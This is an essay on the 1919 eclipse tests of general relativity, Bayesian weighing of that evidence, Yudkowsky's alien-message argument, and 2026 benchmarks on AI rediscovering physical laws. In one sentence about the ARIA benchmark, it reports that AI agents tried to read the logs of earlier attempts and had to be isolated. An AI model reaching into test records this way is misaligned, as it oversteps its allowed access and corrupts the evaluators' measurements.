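Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody took up that second issue in 2020. Earman and Glymour had given the Sobral astrograph a standard deviation of 0.48 arcseconds, close to Príncipe's 0.45, and concluded that the two sets of plates deserved equal weight. But 0.48 is the scatter among the astrograph plates, while 0.45 is the uncertainty of Príncipe's final average and includes systematic error, which pushes all the measurements the same way. The scatter at Príncipe was only 0.22. Earman and Glymour also thought combining the results from all three telescopes would give a value between the two predictions. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody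 did the calculation with the 0.48 figure and got 1.82 ± 0.16 arcseconds, slightly above Einstein's value.

The correction is right, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself. The uncertainty of an average is normally smaller than the scatter of the individual measurements. If the astrograph's errors had been random, its average of 0.86 arcseconds from all the measured stars would have had an uncertainty of only about 0.11, enough to outweigh the 4-inch telescope's result and pull the combined figure down to about 1.2. The two Sobral telescopes would also have disagreed by more than five standard deviations, so at least one must have had a large systematic error. The astrograph is the obvious candidate, because it had visibly lost focus. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody add that its last few plates gave a very different deflection from the earlier ones, which suggests that the instrument was changing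 during the eclipse.

Astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory obtained better evidence when they remeasured the surviving Sobral plates for the centenary of Einstein's birth, and Geoffrey Harvey published the results in 1979. They measured the astrograph plates in both directions, which made it much easier to distinguish a change in the plates' scale from gravitational deflection. The measured deflection rose from 0.93 to 1.55 arcseconds. The two Sobral telescopes together gave 1.87 ± 0.13 arcseconds, within one standard deviation of Einstein's value and more than seven from half that value. Earman and Glymour published a year later without using these measurements.

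One of their criticisms still holds, and William Campbell, the director of the Lick Observatory in California, had already made it in 1923. He wrote that the logic of trusting Príncipe but not the Sobral astrograph did "not seem entirely clear". Eddington's reasons for trusting his scale depended on the assumption that it was the same by day as by night. A cautious reader could ignore Príncipe altogether, which changes the combined result only from 1.93 to 1.98 arcseconds.

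### Was it luck?

Yudkowsky says in an aside that the measurement favoured the theory "essentially by luck". Stephen Hawking similarly wrote in *A Brief History of Time* (1988) that a later examination of the photographs had shown errors as large as the effect, and that the result was either luck or a case of knowing the desired answer. But the uncertainty of the 4-inch result was about a tenth of the deflection, and the new measurements in the 1979 examination reduced it.

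If the half deflection were true, random error would produce a 4-inch result as high as 1.98 arcseconds in fewer than one in a billion tries, and a Príncipe result as high as 1.61 in about one in 20. Yudkowsky's remark therefore fits Eddington's own Príncipe plates better than the 4-inch plates. The British were certainly lucky that the sky cleared at Sobral and that they had brought a second telescope.

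### The result in bits

The strength of the evidence for the full deflection over the half deflection can be expressed in bits. If a telescope measures m arcseconds, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, then

bits = [(m − 0.87)² − (m − 1.75)²] / (2σ² ln 2)

The 4-inch result gives 26 bits, or odds of about 80 million to 1. Príncipe gives about 2 bits, or nearly 4 to 1.

The figure of 80 million is not credible, because the formula assumes that large errors are extremely rare, and one of the three telescopes had just produced one. If the 4-inch telescope had a hidden systematic error of typically 0.3 arcseconds, in addition to its known uncertainty, the 26 bits would shrink to 7.

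We can also allow for error by supposing that the telescope had some chance of failing completely, in which case it could have given any value from 0 to 3 arcseconds. A 10 percent chance of failure leaves about 5 bits of evidence, and a 1 percent chance leaves about 8. Taking more photographs with the same telescope would hardly help, because they would share the same fault. The sharp images and the agreement between individual stars make a failure less likely, so 5 to 8 bits seems a reasonable range, which is strong evidence but far less than 26 bits.

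These figures compare only two predictions. Earman and Glymour objected that Dyson and Eddington had left out other possible values, and they mention a 1922 formula by G. Bertrand that gave 2.0 arcseconds. That value fits the 4-inch result better than general relativity's does, but only by a little over one bit. Bertrand also knew the answer in advance and had an adjustable constant, which Einstein's prediction lacked.

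A second expedition is a better check than extra plates from the first because it is unlikely to repeat the same accidents. Seven teams tried to measure the deflection in Australia in 1922, and three succeeded. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) reports that Campbell and Robert Trumpler of the Lick Observatory found 1.72 ± 0.11 arcseconds. Dyson accepted only after this result that no hidden systematic error had spoiled the 1919 measurement. Later eclipse measurements were surprisingly rough, ranging from about three quarters to four thirds of Einstein's value. Radio astronomers have since confirmed the prediction to a few parts in ten thousand.

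### When may a theorist dismiss a contrary result?

Suppose the 4-inch telescope had measured exactly 0.87 arcseconds, with the same uncertainty of 0.18. The table gives the odds in favour of the full deflection that Einstein would have needed beforehand to go on believing his theory, under the same assumptions about failure as before.

| Chance that the telescope failed | Bits against the full deflection | Prior odds needed to stay at 50% | Prior odds needed to stay at 99% |
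|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 61 to 1 | 6,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 9 | 660 to 1 | 65,000 to 1 |
| none, errors exactly normal | 17 | 155,000 to 1 | 15 million to 1 |

In Yudkowsky's example with 100 million theories, 34 bits of evidence give the right theory odds of 128 to 1. A contrary eclipse result would cut those odds to about 2 to 1 if the telescope had a 10 percent chance of failure, and to about 1 to 5 if it had a 1 percent chance. So a person who was 99 percent sure could reasonably suspect the telescope first, but could not reasonably insist that the theory was still correct. That would require odds of at least thousands to one. Einstein had good evidence from Mercury's orbit by 1919, but he had also been sure of a wrong theory in 1914, so his feeling of certainty could not justify such odds.

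General relativity faced contrary results in 1919. In July, Campbell told the Royal Astronomical Society that photographs from the American eclipse of 1918 ruled out Einstein's value. The plates gave about 1.6 arcseconds when measured east-west but less than 0.6 north-south. Campbell's team later found doubled images and many errors in the calculations, and he never published the result. There were good reasons to distrust the measurement, whatever one thought of the theory.

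The other contrary result was harder to dismiss. The theory predicts that the Sun's gravity shifts sunlight slightly towards the red, and in 1917 Charles St. John of the Mount Wilson Observatory reported no such shift. At the November meeting the physicist Ludwik Silberstein warned that the theory would collapse if the shift stayed unproved. Earman and Glymour report that nobody had claimed to find shifts of the required size before 1919, but several researchers did within a year of the eclipse announcement. They argue that these researchers discarded most of their evidence, partly because the eclipse had convinced them that the theory was true. Reliable measurements came only in the 1960s, and they agreed with Einstein's prediction.

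Einstein had handled an earlier conflict between theory and experiment more carefully than his remark suggests. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann reported that his measurements of fast electrons contradicted special relativity. Einstein replied in 1907 that he could find no mistake in Kaufmann's calculations, and that only a wider range of observations could show whether the experiment or the theory was wrong. He still thought the rival theories improbable, because their assumptions about the electron did not fit into any broader account of physics. About ten years later, other physicists showed that Kaufmann's equipment had been inadequate.

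If the eclipse result had contradicted Einstein's theory, it would also have been sensible to make more observations. If two independent expeditions had each measured 0.87 arcseconds, and each had a 10 percent chance of failure, Einstein would have needed prior odds of nearly 4,000 to 1 just to consider his theory as likely as not.

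## The extension to superintelligence: alien messages, a falling apple and tests on machines

On 22 May 2008, the day after his second post on Einstein, Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, which combines a short story with an argument. He thinks that Einstein, despite his success, used his evidence very inefficiently, so a much better reasoner could conclude more from much less evidence. The story tries to make this believable by casting humans as the superior intelligence.

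### The story

The average IQ in the story is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as binary digits. The digits fall into groups of 32, and after 512 groups (16,384 digits) the sequence roughly starts to repeat, which suggests a grid 512 columns wide. The changes stop after 256 rows, which take a month and a half. The message is 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

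Ten years pass before the next grid arrives. By then two theories have survived. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the physicists show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224. The second grid rules out the cellular automata within 128 bits and lets the physicists guess at laws of motion. The third shows how the motion changes, which forces a major revision, and the fourth adds little. Much later, humanity works out that it lives in a simulation run by slow and rather stupid aliens, and escapes by trickery.

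The story illustrates Yudkowsky's view but is not evidence for it, since he chose an alien physics that his characters could work out. An animated version appeared in September 2024.

### What Yudkowsky claims about the apple

Between the two halves of the story, Yudkowsky turns to our own world. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame, as a hypothesis "under direct consideration", though Newton's mechanics might still be the dominant hypothesis. This is a much weaker claim than the one he made about Einstein, who was sure of the theory. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame alone if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

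His standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of inference. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis. A program k bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so each additional bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the method discards the programs that got them wrong and rescales the weights of the rest. No real computer can do this in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer.

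Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can deduce. On average, one more bit can remove at most half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that the surviving programs together give a probability p that the next bit is 1. A 1 would eliminate a share 1 − p of the probability, and a 0 would eliminate p. The expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is never more than one half. But this limit is generous. A theory that fits in a kilobyte of code starts with a weight of about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, so 8,000 well-chosen bits could in principle raise it to prominence, and a single grid in the story has 500 times as many. Yudkowsky notes two further restrictions: redundant data count only once, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

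Solomonoff induction gives general relativity some weight before the first frame, because some program computes the theory's predictions. The claim about the third frame is therefore meaningful only for a reasoner with limited attention, which has to choose which theories to work out. Yudkowsky doesn't say how probable a theory must be for such a reasoner to work it out.

### What a webcam cannot see

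A computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked the claim in April 2023. He or she takes it to mean that a superintelligence would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of hypotheses after three frames, and would find general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This reading is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal defends the reading by arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, so merely inventing them would be no achievement.

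The critique works well against the stronger reading. A reasoner might learn from the first few frames that objects exist, have three dimensions and can accelerate, but the 21st frame adds almost nothing to the first 20. The frames also lack the information needed to infer Newton's law. Under that law masses attract each other, yet two apples dropped side by side don't visibly approach each other. To explain their fall with Newton's law, the reasoner must postulate an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple. It is simpler to suppose that everything accelerates downwards, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. The frames also don't show whether gravity weakens with the square or the cube of the distance.

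The spaceship is an odd counterexample, because Einstein started from the same comparison in 1907. Taking it seriously would have been a first step towards general relativity, but also towards the mistaken draft theory of 1913.

titotal estimates the attraction between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart. Several of the figures are wrong, mostly because the force in newtons reappears as the acceleration, without division by the apple's mass.

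| Quantity | titotal's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 1 ångström | 13 ångströms |
| Time until they collide in empty space | 5 days | about 30 hours |
| Mercury's unexplained motion per century | 38 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |

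The conclusion still holds with the corrected values. A gentle breeze would push each apple with about 0.02 newtons, roughly seven billion times the force between them.

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. At 30 frames per second, the third frame comes 1/15 of a second after the first. An apple released at the first frame has then fallen

½gt² = ½ × 9.8 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.022 metres

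Near the ground, general relativity changes Newton's answer by a fraction of about GM/(c²R), where M and R are now the mass and radius of the Earth. This fraction is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which moves the apple by 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If the camera can locate the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre, the formula applied earlier to the eclipse plates gives less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits in favour of Einstein. Collecting one bit would take about 60 trillion such videos, even if all the errors were random. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help, because a Newtonian could attribute the difference to a very slightly heavier planet. The bending of light is no easier to see, because a ray crossing a three-metre room drops by less than the width of a proton.

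### Simplicity and other clues

Three frames therefore barely change the prior odds between the two theories. If general relativity takes d more bits to write down than Newton's theory, Solomonoff's weights make it 2ᵈ times less probable. Ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less probable, and 100 extra bits about 10³⁰ times. Whether a limited reasoner would consider it at all depends on d, which nobody has calculated.

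Readers who debated the critique disagreed even about which theory is simpler. Newton's law has fewer symbols and needs only flat space, while Einstein's equation is short but presupposes the geometry of curved spaces. One defender of Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would know that geometry as well as we know Euclid's, and that the critics were confusing a law that is easy to compute with one that is easy to state. The critic granted that general relativity might be simpler for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but not for someone with only three pictures.

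The answer also depends on the programming language. Translating a program from one language into another lengthens it by at most a fixed number of bits, and with enough relevant data this difference stops mattering. Here there are almost no relevant data, so one choice of language could favour Newton's theory and another Einstein's.

Other defenders looked for evidence elsewhere in the picture, such as shadows and the refraction of light by drops of water on the apple. A reasoner who worked out the laws of electromagnetism from these effects could go on to special relativity and then to gravity. This is the most promising reply, because Einstein also drew on the rest of physics to reach his theory. But he had the results of a century of experiments on electricity and magnetism, whereas a webcam records only the brightness of three broad bands of colour at each pixel, which, as the critic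 pointed out, is not a spectrum.

One reader also argued from size, guessing that the fundamental laws take up less than a kilobyte while a few images contain megabytes. Another replied that the laws are only a small part of the hypothesis, because a program that predicts the pixels must also describe the camera, a planet with apples on it and how all of these produce the image. Since the method penalises every bit of length equally, it may rank a more complicated law higher if that law leads more directly to the pixels. The first reader supposed that a megabyte would cover the extra description. Neither could check this, but if the guess was right, the description of the scene would be a thousand times longer than the laws and would use up most of the information in the images.

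titotal had also set a trap. The apple and the grass in the sample pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity. A reasoner who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made, though possibly right about the world of the people who made them.

Yudkowsky's claim holds up if taken literally, but mainly because it is so weak. A mind with enough time for pure mathematics could list general relativity among the possible laws without seeing an apple. The frames might help by showing that things move and accelerate, but they aren't enough to distinguish Einstein's theory from the many others that fit them.

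### Messages that people have decoded

The decoding half of the story is easier to test. In June 2022 a LessWrong user posted a 16,760-byte file as a mock alien message and gave readers two weeks to find the process that had generated it, which they did in two days.

The file contained 2,095 numbers. The program behind it started with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and went through the list in order. If the next two numbers were both between −2 and 2, it added three numbers to the end of the list: their product plus one, their difference, and the negative of that difference. Otherwise it added half of the next number. One participant discovered that the file made sense as ordinary 64-bit decimal numbers, because the first few were round when read that way. Others plotted the data and spotted pairs that differed only in sign. The winner noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones, found the remaining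 rules by trial and error, and reproduced the file exactly with about 15 lines of code. Standard compression software had shrunk the file only to 59 percent of its size.

The organiser took this as evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. Every programmer knows the number format, and the file recorded each step of the process, whereas a webcam records only a few effects of a much larger system.

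A message in a less familiar format took longer to decode. In May 2023 a European spacecraft at Mars transmitted a simulated alien signal as part of an art project. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) describes how some 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio data in 10 days. It took a year for a father and daughter to decode it as a picture of five amino acids. Researchers have also worked on automating an early step in decoding such messages. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, reports on a method that looks for order in a string of bits to work out the number and size of the message's dimensions. Yudkowsky's characters do this within five hours.

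### Machines that have read only old books

Language models allow a test closer to Einstein's own situation. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"; Zhang, 2026) describes the proposal and several early attempts, drawing on a report in *Nature*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also suggests testing whether AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

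The date is well chosen, because Einstein needed no observations made after 1911. If a model without later knowledge found his theory, that would show the evidence was sufficient for a reasoner of the model's ability, and so for an ideal one. A failure would show much less, since the model might be a poor reasoner. Even a success would not show whether Einstein was entitled to be certain. To judge that, researchers would need to know how many wrong theories the model proposed along with the right one, and how confident it was in each.

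Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to Zhang, Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old texts without grasping the physics. Even a success with gravity would have been hard to interpret, because the elevator thought experiment had already given the model Einstein's starting point.

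Keeping later knowledge out of a model is also difficult. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model that was supposed to contain no knowledge from after 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Historical collections contain wrongly dated documents, and libraries introduce errors when they digitise them.

Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, rather than on old books, and then examined what law of gravity it had learned. Zhang reports that it had a different law for each system, all of them wrong. The model had learned something about orbits, but not the one short rule that explains them all, the kind of hypothesis that Solomonoff's weights favour.

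### Machines in invented worlds

Researchers can rule out remembered answers by testing AI systems on invented laws of nature. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, presents the Albert Benchmark. It has five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world follows about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. An AI system has up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses, run experiments with simulated instruments and submit a theory. Each model gets three attempts per world, and only the best one counts.

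GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months. ARIA doesn't deduct points for false rules, so a system that submits many guesses can score as well as one that submits only correct rules. In early runs the agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, and the team had to isolate them.

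*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) does penalise theories that predict badly. It tests AIs on 22 worlds with features such as hidden particles, extra dimensions or forces that vary over time. The AI places particles, sees noisy records of their motion, then submits a working law and an explanation in words. To pass, the law must predict new trajectories with less than 10 percent error, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 when another language model marks it against a rubric written by experts. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds when given one attempt and half when given five. GPT-5.5 passed 22 percent with one attempt and 36 percent with five.

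GPT-5.5 made the more accurate predictions of the two but explained the worlds less well. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers, as physicists did on Yudkowsky's imaginary Earth when they kept adding correction factors to Newton's theory. They also cite an analysis of AI agents in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the recorded chains of reasoning. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would never ignore evidence, so we can infer little from these scores about how much one could learn from the same data.

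Low scores can also come from bad tests. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that a team led from Yale re-examined 250 answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks and found real physics errors in only 12. After the team repaired the questions, scores that had been as low as 30 percent rose to as much as 94 percent. Those benchmarks tested known physics, but graders can also make mistakes on tests set in invented worlds.

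### Does discovery need a leap?

Some researchers doubt that more capable models of the present kind would find general relativity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. It shows a leap from experience to a set of axioms, from which consequences follow by logic. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences if somebody supplied Einstein's assumptions, but he calls such models "structurally incapable" of the leap. He argues that Einstein had too little data to generalise from, so searching for a compact description of observations can't explain the discovery.

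This shows that Einstein couldn't have generalised from observations of gravity alone. But Yudkowsky also counts the other laws of physics as data, and Zahavy's argument doesn't show that compression fails for a reasoner who can use everything physicists knew in 1911.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* They sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and count general relativity as a framework. They list AI discoveries of the first two kinds, but as of July 2026 they put only a question mark under the third. They blame this partly on incentives, because the most celebrated systems, such as those that forecast weather or protein shapes, learn to predict from huge datasets and don't have to state a principle. New frameworks in physics have often begun with sparse data.

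Mathematics already offers some evidence against a strict barrier. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan, whose planetary model had failed to find Newton's law, called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. Zhang contrasts the disproof with Einstein's work because the AI combined ideas that were already in the literature. But Einstein also combined existing ideas, including Riemann's geometry and much of his own draft theory.
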